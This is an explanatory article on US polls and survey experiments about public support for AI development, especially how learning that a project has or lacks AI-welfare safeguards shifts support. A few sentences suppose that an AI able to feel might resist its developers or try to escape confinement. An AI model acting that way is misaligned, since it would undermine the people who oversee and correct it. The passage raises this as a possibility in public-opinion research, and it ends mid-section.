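# How information about AI safeguards changes public support for AI development

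## How researchers measure public support for AI development

Public support for AI development is the extent to which people want companies and governments to continue building more capable AI. Researchers measure it with opinion polls and survey experiments. In a poll, everyone in a sample answers the same question, which gives the percentages for and against. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups within the sample read different texts before answering, and researchers estimate the effect of a text by comparing the groups' answers. Only an experiment can show whether people change their answers after receiving safety information, meaning any statement about whether an AI system's risks are under control. However, the size of a change means little without knowing the initial level of support, and people in the United States are generally wary of AI development.

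### Where American opinion stands

In late September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in their country. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of sampling error is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, so the share of all American adults who think AI is developing too quickly is probably between 61% and 67%. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) held this view.

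People who say AI is developing too quickly do not necessarily want development to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16–18, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The prevailing view was also that the US must develop AI to compete, and that the government should do more to restrict the technology than to promote it.

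Other pollsters who asked about pace got broadly similar answers, though the figures varied considerably. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were satisfied with the pace, 2% wanted it to be faster and 16% were not sure. In late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 22% were satisfied with the pace and 1% wanted it to be faster. On a similar question earlier in May, 71% answered "too fast". However, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of the voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast. Some of the variation may come from whether pollsters surveyed voters or all adults, and whether they offered a "not sure" option. Comparing figures from different pollsters is therefore not a reliable way to identify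 a trend.

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question year after year. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In June 2026, only 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In a more recent ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, from October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

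All of these pollsters interviewed Americans. Their figures are no guide to opinion in Britain, India or China.

### Four outcomes that reports merge

Survey results on public support for AI development cover at least four different questions, and the answers to one can change without the others changing. News stories tend to report all of these results as "support for AI".

One measure is whether people support a particular project, such as a company's plan to train a certain system or a data center, the warehouse of computers on which AI runs. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centers in their own communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed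 a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Most of this opposition might have arisen against any large building that uses a lot of water, so it would be a mistake to count it as opposition to AI.

Support for AI development in general is hard to measure because the usual questions are about the technology itself. Asking whether AI is "good or bad for society", or whether people are "more excited or more concerned", doesn't measure whether they want its development to continue. A person who dislikes AI may still want their own country to develop it because a rival will. The same person can also think AI is good for them but bad for society. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 50% said AI was good for them personally, and 57% called it bad for society. The two shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the sample must have said both.

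Questions about slowing AI development can measure either opinions about its speed or support for a policy. The 64% in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion about speed, and AP-NORC did not ask them to choose a policy. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by a campaign group, came closer to measuring support for a policy. Nearly three-quarters backed slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause. More than a third of the sample must have backed both, which is consistent with wanting a pause followed by slow development. The two shares therefore cannot be treated as opposing groups.

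Surveys also ask about regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked instead whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. People's answers to that question depend partly on what they believe the government has already done, and they may be quite wrong about that. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought tech firms had done too little to prevent harm (NDTV, *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, 2026), but that complaint alone doesn't show which rules people want.

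People can favor both AI development and strict rules, and this combination is common. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important aim for the government, and about half rated promoting technological innovation that highly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. At least roughly three in ten adults must therefore have rated both aims that highly.

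*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults about AI systems that can perceive and feel. Sixty-six percent agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% agreed with a ban, and 41% opposed one. Many respondents who wanted regulation therefore did not support a ban. Similarly, researchers who find that a text raises demand for regulation still need a separate question to test whether it lowers support for development.

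### How a survey experiment works

In a hypothetical experiment, ten people answer the question "Do you support or oppose this company's plan to build a more capable AI system?" on a five-point scale: strongly oppose (−2), oppose (−1), neither (0), support (1), strongly support (2). Researchers randomly assign five of them to the control group, which sees only the question. In some studies, the control group first reads an unrelated text. The other five, the treatment group, first read that the company has no means of shutting the system down if it behaves dangerously.

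Suppose the control group answers 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, which makes a mean of 0.4. The treatment group answers 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2, a mean of −0.4. The estimated effect of the sentence is the treatment mean minus the control mean:

−0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8

That is most of one step on the scale.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in support between groups to the information about safeguards that one group read. People who already follow news about AI safety differ from people who don't in education, politics and much else, so a poll that only compared the two would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the information. Randomly assigning who reads the information spreads such differences evenly across the groups, apart from chance variation.

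With only ten people, chance could plausibly explain the difference of 0.8 between the groups. The variance of the answers (a measure of how far they spread around the mean) is 1.3 in each group, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.3/5 + 1.3/5) ≈ 0.72. The standard error is roughly how much the difference would vary from one random assignment to the next, and 0.8 is barely larger. With 500 people in each group and the same variance, the standard error would fall to about 0.07, and chance would no longer be a credible explanation for a difference of 0.8.

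A difference between means also does not show whose support changed or by how much. The difference would be −0.8 if four of the five treated people each dropped one step on the scale, or if one person dropped from strong support to strong opposition and the other four did not change. The researcher cannot tell which happened from the means alone, because each person sees only one version and nobody knows how they would have answered after seeing the other.

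The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland briefs its respondents on AI, with arguments for and against each policy, before asking for their views. If everyone gets the same briefing, the answers show what briefed people want, but not how much the briefing influenced them. Measuring that influence would take an experiment with an unbriefed group for comparison.

### Framing and information

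Experimenters can vary a text's wording, emphasis or facts. Researchers often call all of these changes "framing", but strictly, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by how something is described. Pollsters worry about such effects in ordinary surveys too. In the methods note to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026), they caution that question wording and order can influence results.

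Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words. For example, "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" describe the same operation. If people who read the first sentence favor the operation more than people who read the second, the wording caused the difference, because nothing else varied.

Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others. One group might read about AI's role in finding new drugs, while another reads about the jobs it may destroy. Both texts can be accurate, but they contain different information, and readers may well learn something from either. This makes a shift in opinion harder to interpret, because it may come from what the text emphasized or from what readers learned.

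In an information treatment, the researcher gives a new fact to a randomly chosen group and withholds it from another. The statement "there are no safeguards" is an information treatment rather than an equivalence frame, which presents the same fact in different words. Both versions of an equivalence frame can be true at the same time, as with "90% survive" and "10% die". "The project has safeguards" and "the project has no safeguards" can't both be true of the same project, so a respondent who likes the first and dislikes the second is being consistent. An equivalence frame about safeguards would compare "the safeguards stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests" with "the safeguards let 5 of every 100 dangerous requests through".

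I think it matters whether a result is called an equivalence effect or an information effect, because people draw different conclusions from the two labels. An equivalence effect suggests that opinion depends on wording, and that a company could win people over by choosing better words. An information effect may only mean that people care whether safeguards exist. The distinction also matters for honest communicators, who may choose freely between two equivalent descriptions but may say "there are safeguards" only if there are.

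The categories overlap in practice. Reading about safeguards also reminds people that AI has dangers, which may shift their opinion by itself, as an emphasis frame would. An experimenter can separate the two effects by adding a group that reads about the dangers but not the safeguards.

### Safeguards for whom

"Safeguards" can mean two things. Human-safety safeguards, such as tests before release or a reliable way to switch a system off, protect people from harm by AI. AI-welfare safeguards would protect an AI system from suffering, if it can suffer, for instance by limiting experiments that might distress it. A measure may do only one of these. For example, a switch that shuts a system down at once protects the people around it but not the system, which might have an interest in staying on.

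AI-welfare safeguards make sense only in light of two concepts, subjective experience and moral status. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for their respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". It includes perceiving, as in seeing or hearing, and feeling, as in pleasure or pain. A thermostat registers heat but presumably has no subjective experience. An entity has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status, but a painting that deserves protection only because people love it does not.

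In many ethical theories, subjective experience is a condition of moral status, and psychologists have found that lay people rely heavily on it when they judge whether an entity matters morally. But someone can believe that an entity has subjective experience without believing that it has moral status. When Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose that an AI system had subjective experience, respondents were still largely divided over whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake.

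In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of a parallel sample of 582 AI researchers agreed that developers should begin implementing safeguards now to prevent potential risks and harms. The question did not specify which risks, or who might be harmed. Because the survey was about AI systems with subjective experience, some respondents may have been thinking of the systems and others of themselves and their families. The 85% figure is therefore evidence that people like safeguards, but it does not measure how many want safeguards for AI welfare. Similarly, if an experimenter tells people that an AI system is or is not protected from suffering, their answers do not show how they would respond to news about their own protection.

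## Why "no safeguards" lowers support more than "safeguards" raises it

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues included an experiment on AI-welfare safeguards. Respondents imagined working for a company whose AI system might have subjective experience, and said how much they supported the project. One group read that the project had safeguards to protect the system from suffering, another read that it had none, and a control group read nothing about safeguards. Telling members of the public that the project had no AI-welfare safeguards lowered their mean support by 0.74 on a scale from −2 to 2, while telling them it had safeguards raised support by only 0.21. Among AI researchers, the drop was 1.12 and the rise was 0.02.

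This imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop exceeded the rise by 0.53 for the public (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.9) and by 1.10 for AI researchers (about 0.65 to 1.55), based on a rough calculation from the published standard deviations and group sizes.

At least five explanations are possible, and each has consequences that a new experiment could check.

| Explanation | Why the two messages differ | What else should be true |
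|---|---|---|
| Assumed safeguards | People already presume that safeguards exist, so only their absence is news | Where people presume there are none, the good news should have the larger effect |
| Negativity | Bad news counts for more than equally good news | The imbalance should remain whatever people presumed |
| Reminder | Either message brings the danger to mind, which costs support | Mentioning the danger alone should lower support |
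| Doubt | People discount assurances more than admissions | A more credible source should make the good news work better |
| Negligence | "No safeguards" reads as a charge against the company | A good excuse for the absence should shrink the drop |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. Most of the research behind them concerns safeguards for human safety, for instance at nuclear plants or phone masts, and nobody has tested whether it applies to safeguards for an AI system.

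### Assumed safeguards

A simple model shows how far presumption alone could go. Suppose that people in the control group don't know whether the project has safeguards, but think it does with probability p. Suppose also that their support is an average of what they would feel in each case, weighted by that probability. Then

control = p × safeguards + (1 − p) × none

where "control", "safeguards" and "none" are the mean support in the three groups. Solving for p gives

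p = (control − none) / (safeguards − none)

The public's means were 0.04 in the control group, 0.25 with safeguards and −0.70 without, so p is (0.04 + 0.70) / (0.25 + 0.70) = 0.74 / 0.95 ≈ 0.78. For AI researchers, p is (0.52 + 0.60) / (0.54 + 0.60) = 1.12 / 1.14 ≈ 0.98. Dreksler and colleagues published the means but did not calculate p.

On this model, the public answered as if the project had a 78% chance of having safeguards, and AI researchers answered as if it almost certainly had them. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 55% to 101% for the public and about 76% to 120% for researchers. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the upper ends only mean that the data are compatible with everyone taking safeguards for granted. The intervals overlap too much to show that researchers considered safeguards more likely than the public did.

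The model makes the strong assumptions that readers fully believe whichever message they get and that the message changes only their belief about safeguards. It also assumes that support rises linearly with belief, so someone who is 78% sure that safeguards exist would be 78% of the way from their "no safeguards" answer to their "safeguards" answer. A person who would accept the project only when nearly certain of the safeguards would not fit this assumption. Averaging the answers also treats the steps on the five-point scale as equal.

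The full spread of answers offers a partial check. If 78% of the public's control group had answered like the safeguards group and the rest like the no-safeguards group, about 16% would have strongly opposed the project and 14% would have strongly supported it. The actual shares were close, at 15% and 12%. The fit is worse for AI researchers. The model implies that 4% would strongly oppose the project and 15% would strongly support it, but the actual shares were 8% and 22%. With fewer than 180 researchers in each group, that mismatch could easily be chance.

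Most respondents probably had no belief about AI-welfare safeguards before the survey. The public's median estimate in the same survey was a 5% chance that an AI system already had subjective experience, and someone who has never considered that a machine might suffer has probably never wondered whether a company prevents it. A looser version of the explanation is more plausible, in which people assume a project is decently run until they learn otherwise. That assumption might well be weaker for human-safety safeguards, because many Americans think tech firms have done too little to prevent harm.

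Researchers could test the model by asking the control group, "How likely is it that this project has measures to keep the system from suffering?" The question would have to come after people state their support, because asking it earlier would suggest the idea to them. An average answer near 78% among the public would be evidence for the model, and an average of 30% would be strong evidence against it. If the model is right, people who answer near zero should also support the project about as little as the no-safeguards group did.

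A stronger test would change the presumption by telling an additional, randomly assigned group that few companies in the industry have such safeguards, without saying whether this one does. If that lowered p to 0.2, mean support under the model would be −0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = −0.51. Learning that the company has safeguards would then raise support by 0.76, while learning that it has none would lower support by only 0.19, reversing the imbalance. A general tendency to weigh bad news more heavily would not produce that reversal.

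### Whether bad news weighs more

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which later researchers call the asymmetry principle. He compared college students' responses to good and bad events connected with nuclear power and found that the bad events had a much greater effect on their reported trust. According to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), he attributed this to negative psychological tendencies, which Siegrist and Cvetkovich later called "negativity bias".

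Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. As their title indicates, they also considered what people already believed. Someone who already dislikes a technology may accept bad news about it because it confirms their view. A preference for confirming news would then look like a general tendency to give bad news more weight. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, and gives evidence that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered.

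The closest parallel to the safeguards experiment outside AI contradicts the principle. *Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations* (Eitzinger and Wiedemann, 2008) surveyed 640 people online and found that learning a destination had proper safety measures increased trust at least as much as learning it lacked them increased distrust, and in some cases more. The paper concluded that the asymmetry depends on the source of the risk and may not hold for risks people take voluntarily, such as going on holiday.

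AI development is probably closer to nuclear power in this respect, since hardly anyone can choose whether a company trains a new system. But the tourism result shows that the strength of negativity varies between subjects, so researchers can't assume that what they find for one applies to another. The result also weakens the assumed-safeguards explanation if tourists assume that hotels and beaches have safety measures. They may assume much less about unfamiliar places, though, which would again make the two explanations hard to tell apart.

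All of these researchers measured trust, whereas Dreksler and colleagues measured support for a project. Trust can fall without support falling, since a person may lose trust in the operator of a nuclear plant and still want the electricity.

### How risk information changes judged benefits

Safety information may affect support by changing how beneficial people think a technology is, as well as how dangerous. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people often judge a technology's risks and benefits from the same overall feeling about it, a shortcut it called the affect heuristic. If this is right, a person who learns that a technology is safer will like it more and therefore think it more beneficial, even without learning anything about its benefits.

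To test this, they had students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each one's risks or benefits, and then rate them again. The low-risk text on nuclear power was largely about safeguards for human safety. Readers learned that every plant has federal regulators on site and that the plants can resist accidents. Their mean rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their mean rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention any benefits.

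Many individuals did not respond this way. Across 657 cases of one person reading one text, the rating that the text targeted moved in the intended direction in 50% of cases, stayed the same in 33% and moved in the opposite direction in 16%. When the targeted rating moved as intended, the other rating moved as predicted in only 45% of cases. Low-risk texts also moved the targeted rating as intended more often than high-risk texts did (58% against 47%), which is the opposite of what a negativity bias would suggest. This may be partly because people already rated nuclear power as very risky, which left less room for the rating to rise.

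In a separate experiment with 54 Australian students, Finucane and colleagues found that the link was stronger when people had about five seconds for each rating. Ratings of risk and benefit had a significant negative correlation for 13 of 23 hazards under time pressure, compared with two when people could take their time. This may affect survey results, since many people complete surveys quickly.

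Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The main finding held, with low-risk texts raising perceived benefits by 0.74 and high-risk texts lowering them by 1.01. But telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier, so that part of the experiment did not replicate. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feeling causes the link between perceived risk and benefit. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

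The affect heuristic could make both effects larger, but it doesn't explain why they are unequal. If it applies to AI projects, people who are told that a project has no safeguards may see it as both more dangerous and less beneficial, and so support it less. Telling people that a project has safeguards should shift both judgments in the opposite direction.

In the replication, the high-risk texts had about 1.4 times the effect of the low-risk texts, which gives a rough idea of how strong ordinary negativity is. In the safeguards experiment, the public's support fell 3.5 times as much as it rose, but that ratio is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true ratio of 1.4. For AI researchers, the ratio is probably at least 3. Negativity of ordinary strength could therefore explain the public's answers but not, on its own, the researchers'. The comparison is loose because the two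 experiments used different scales and measured different things.

### When a precaution sounds like a warning

Announcing a safeguard can also suggest that there is something to guard against. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this with radiation from mobile phones and their masts. In their first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read that possible risks were widely debated and that an international commission considered current exposure limits adequate. One group read only this, while each of the other groups also read about one precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter.

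People who read about a precaution felt more threatened on average than those who did not. The difference was statistically significant for the protection of schools and hospitals and for the Swiss limits, and borderline for a recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible (p = 0.074, where p is now the probability of a difference this large arising by chance). In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was involving residents in choosing mast sites. Reading about it lowered trust that public health was protected but did not significantly change how threatened people felt.

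A reminder of the danger cannot fully explain these results, because every group had already read about the debate. Readers probably also took the precautions as evidence of risk. They had just learned that the existing limits were adequate, and news of additional measures may have made them wonder whether the authorities believed this. A statement that a project has safeguards does not contradict an earlier assurance, so it might cause less alarm.

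Later work partly supports the finding. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* reports a follow-up experiment in which precautions again raised concern and did not increase trust. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* reports an experiment in nine countries, with effects that varied by country. In most other experiments on mobile phones, precautionary advice made people see more risk, although it had no effect in one that used full information brochures.

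*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of chatbot users, comes close to testing the reminder explanation with AI. It reports that people who received prompts about AI risks while using chatbots came to see the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots showed no corresponding change. Thirteen people in the follow-up described the prompts as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net, so the same kind of message can apparently both alert and reassure. However, the study did not test whether people wanted companies to build more capable chatbots.

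Alarm and reassurance together could produce the whole imbalance in the safeguards experiment. Suppose that any mention of the system's possible suffering lowers support by r points, and that learning of safeguards raises it by a points while learning of their absence lowers it by the same a points. Support then rises by a − r with safeguards and drops by a + r without them. For the public, a = 0.475 and r = 0.265 give exactly the observed rise of 0.21 and drop of 0.74. For AI researchers, the values are a = 0.57 and r = 0.55. This model reproduces the means as well as the earlier one did, without assuming that people already expected safeguards or that they give bad news more weight than good news.

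The two models predict different support in a group that Dreksler and colleagues did not include, one that reads about possible suffering but nothing about safeguards. If the reminder model is right, the public's mean support in that group should be about −0.23. If people presume safeguards, and still do after reading about possible suffering, mean support should stay near 0.04.

### Doubt and negligence

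The 78% figure equals the public's initial belief that safeguards exist, p, only if people fully believe the message saying they do. If people who read the message think it is true with probability q, the formula gives p divided by q, their belief before the message relative to their belief after it. With q at 0.5, the public's initial belief would be 0.39. So 0.78 is the highest value p could have, provided the model's other assumptions hold.

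Doubt about the company's assurances could explain why support rose only slightly when people read about safeguards, but it doesn't easily explain why support fell so much when they read there were none. If people already expected no safeguards and disbelieved the company's assurances, the control group should have been almost as opposed as the group that read there were none, but it was much more favorable. Respondents also had limited reason to doubt the safeguards, because the experiment presented them as a fact in an imagined scenario where respondents worked for the company. A real company's press release would invite more suspicion.

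*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how Americans' perception of AI risk and their trust in government, companies and AI systems relate to their support for regulation. These correlations cannot show that distrust stops assurances about safeguards from raising support for AI development. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly varies who gives the assurance.

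The negligence explanation is that people may see a company as careless or cruel if it believes its system can suffer and does nothing about it. They may then withdraw support even if they think the suffering is unlikely. Having safeguards earns little credit because people see it as the minimum a company should do. This explanation also depends on a presumption, but one about what a company ought to do, which people can hold without predicting that the company will do it.

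An experiment could test whether people are reacting to the missing protection or to negligence by varying the reason safeguards are absent. One group would read that nobody yet knows how to make them, and another that the company rejected them because of the cost. The AI system is equally unprotected in both versions, so support should be the same if people care only about its protection, and lower in the second group if they are punishing negligence.

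### Which explanations the data can separate

The existing experiment shows that people did not treat the two messages as equal and opposite news, and that doubt alone does not explain the results. There is no sign that mentioning safeguards lowered support overall, although a small net loss among AI researchers is still consistent with the data. Assumed safeguards, negligence, and a combination of alarm and reassurance all remain possible explanations for both groups, because three mean scores per group are too few to choose between them.

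The simplest explanation of the researchers' answers is still that they assumed there would be safeguards. If nearly all of them did, telling them about safeguards would add almost nothing to their support. The reminder model gives the same result only if alarm and reassurance cancel almost exactly. That simplicity is a reason to test this explanation first, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is true, since nobody asked the respondents what they had assumed.

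If the imbalance arises mainly because people assume safeguards exist, it could change as their expectations change. News that safeguards exist would raise support more among people who expect companies not to have them. Some of the public may already expect companies to lack human-safety safeguards, so repeating the experiment with those safeguards could produce a noticeably larger rise.

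## How the perceived moral status of AI changes the response

The safeguards that Dreksler and colleagues described in their experiment would spare an AI system pain but would not directly protect the people around it. A person who thinks no machine can feel pain has little reason to care whether such safeguards exist. Their effect on public support may therefore depend on whether people believe an AI system can feel, and on what they think follows if it can.

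### Victims and threats

Believing that an AI system can feel may lower support for building it in two ways. People may worry that the system will suffer, and object to the project much as they might object to a farm that mistreats its animals. They may also worry that a system with feelings will have wants of its own and act on them against people's wishes.

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds draw a related distinction between experience, such as hunger, fear and pain, and agency, such as self-control and memory (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025). That paper, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, links sentience, the capacity for positive and negative experiences, mainly to experience. But it notes that seeing a system as sentient can also affect how much agency people perceive in it, particularly the capacity to do harm.

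The two worries also appear separately in the philosophical debate. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) lists AI suffering and human disempowerment as distinct risks of conscious AI, and recommends against intentionally building conscious AI. A reader worried about only one of these risks could still accept that recommendation.

Demand for safeguards is just as ambiguous. Two people might agree that developers need safeguards for AI systems that can feel, but one may mean rules against training methods that cause distress, while the other means confining the system to an isolated computer so it can't escape. They would give the same survey answer, even though the first might consider permanent isolation cruel.

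Support for AI-welfare safeguards doesn't prove that people care about the AI. An AI in pain might have a motive to resist its developers, so someone who cares only about human safety could still want the developers to keep the AI comfortable.

Believing that AI can feel might also make people more supportive of building it. Fernandez and colleagues report that some people expect machines with feelings and empathy to understand human values better, which could make them safer. The researchers themselves are not persuaded, but anyone who is would have a reason to welcome AI that can feel.

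### What people say about AI that can feel

The table shows the percentages of the public and of AI researchers who agreed and who disagreed with five statements in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Everyone else answered "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know".

| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
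| Developers should never build them | 41 / 31 | 17 / 59 |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems | 59 / 14 | 46 / 25 |
| They would be able to behave more morally toward humanity than other AI systems | 38 / 24 | 31 / 34 |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85 / 4 | 68 / 20 |
| Society should protect their welfare for their own sake | 43 / 32 | 46 / 30 |

More people expected danger than better behavior. The two answers are compatible, because a system able to behave more morally may not do so.

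Not everyone who thought these systems more dangerous opposed creating them. Among researchers, 46% saw a greater danger but only 17% agreed that developers should never build them, so at least 29% held the first view without the second. Among the public, at least 18% did. Some of these people may think safeguards can control the danger, or that the benefits justify it.

Neither route explains all of the demand for safeguards. At least 42% of the public wanted safeguards now without agreeing that society should protect the systems' welfare for their own sake (85% minus 43%). At least 26% wanted them without agreeing that subjective experience makes AI more dangerous (85% minus 59%). Among researchers, both minimums are 22%. All four minimums are approximate because each person saw only seven of the fourteen statements about governance and risk.

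Some respondents may want safeguards on any powerful AI system, whether or not it can feel. The statement about safeguards didn't specify whom they would protect, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate concern for people from concern for AI systems.

The survey data could narrow the possibilities. Everyone was asked about AI welfare, so roughly 380 members of the public answered both that question and the one about safeguards. About 180 should have seen both the safeguards statement and the danger statement. The threat route would look more important if support for safeguards were much higher among people who see greater danger, but about equal among people who do and don't care about AI welfare. This comparison would still show only a correlation.

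One published correlation fits poorly with the victim route. Members of the public who used generative AI more often were more willing to protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. If concern for possible victims were the main reason for wanting a ban, these frequent users should have been more favorable to one. Instead, they were more opposed to a ban and more supportive of building such systems. They were also less likely to think the systems dangerous, which is consistent with the threat route.

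However, a general liking for AI could explain this whole pattern. People who enjoy using chatbots might wish them well, fear them less and want more of them, as the affect heuristic would predict. The analysis was also exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues did not correct for the number of relationships they tested, so some of those they found may be due to chance.

### How much feeling matters to moral status

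The victim route works only if people think that a system's ability to feel gives it some moral status. Dreksler and colleagues tested this by asking whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake", on a scale from −2 to 2. The public's mean rating was −0.58 for AI without subjective experience, 0.10 for AI with it and 1.61 for animals. AI researchers' mean ratings were −1.08, 0.15 and 1.43, respectively.

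The public's rating of AI with subjective experience was about 31% of the way from its rating of unfeeling AI to its rating of animals. For researchers, the figure was 49%. Both groups still rated such AI slightly below business corporations, which the public rated 0.24 and researchers rated 0.18. Respondents saw the two kinds of AI in the same list, so they may have exaggerated the difference between them.

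The difference may matter less to the public because people also give moral weight to abilities besides feeling. On a scale from 0 to 4, both groups gave a mean rating of 2.65 for how much subjective experience contributes to deserving moral consideration. But the public gave intelligence a mean rating of 2.35, while researchers gave it 1.58. The public may therefore think an intelligent system that feels nothing has a stronger moral claim than researchers do.

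If the victim route operates in the safeguards experiment, researchers' support should fall more than the public's when they read that nobody is protecting the AI system. It fell by 1.12, compared with 0.74 for the public. The difference of 0.38 is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.73. Researchers and the public also ended at similar levels (−0.60 and −0.70), so the researchers' larger drop reflects their higher starting point. The public may have started lower because it already thought the system more dangerous, which would be the threat route.

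The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that a system can feel before giving it moral consideration, and the median researcher 65%. In the experiment, respondents read that they had "come to believe" that the system "may have" subjective experience, which might imply less confidence than that. Yet support fell sharply in both groups when there were no safeguards. Perhaps people expect a company to take precautions well before they would grant the system moral status. Or they may have been reacting to the company's negligence, in which case the system's moral status would matter less.

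Both groups were more willing to give such a system duties than protections. If they were confident that it had subjective experience, 77% of the public would hold it accountable for its actions and 85% would give it a responsibility to treat all other beings well, but only 48% would give it legal protection from harm and mistreatment. Evidently, many people think an AI system with feelings can both do wrong and be wronged. This is only weak evidence for the threat route, because people can want a system to behave well without expecting it to behave badly.

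### Concern and fear in the AIMS survey

For the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Anthis and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023. They put additional questions to 1,099 others between May and July 2023. They defined sentience for respondents by experiences "such as happiness and suffering", which is narrower than subjective experience because it leaves out seeing and hearing.

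In 2023, Anthis and colleagues showed one sample some statements about "sentient" robots and AIs and showed another sample the same statements about all robots and AIs. Seventy-one percent agreed that sentient robots and AIs deserve respect, compared with 56% for all robots and AIs. Sixty-five percent agreed that it is wrong to physically damage sentient ones without their consent, compared with 46% for all robots and AIs. Agreement that torturing them is wrong was about 16 percentage points higher when the statement specified sentient AI.

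But sentience made little difference to support for campaigns against exploiting AI. Support was 56% when the campaigns were for sentient AI and 53% when they were for all AI, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The victim route may therefore affect what people consider wrong more than what they want done about it. These figures come from two separate surveys rather than a randomized experiment, but both samples were nationally representative and were surveyed within a few months of each other.

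How much concern people express also depends on what they are asked to support. In the same year, 68% agreed that if large language models (the systems behind chatbots) develop the capacity to suffer, "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering". Only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A duty to avoid unnecessary suffering leaves developers free to decide what is necessary, whereas a legal right could stop a project.

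Fear of AI was also widespread. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of respondents who thought AI might harm people in the United States rose from 65% to 70%, and the share who thought it might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%. Agreement with general statements of moral concern for AI did not change significantly on any item, although people expressed more concern for ten of eleven specific types of AI, such as companion robots. Anthis and colleagues also found that opposition to building digital minds, their term for AI systems that seem to have mental faculties, increased. The timing fits somewhat better with fear of AI driving this opposition than with moral concern for AI driving it, but both may have contributed.

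### Why one survey found a majority for a ban

In 2023, 69% of AIMS respondents supported banning the development of sentient AI. A year later, only 31% of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. The 38-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, so it must come from differences in the questions, the respondents or the dates.

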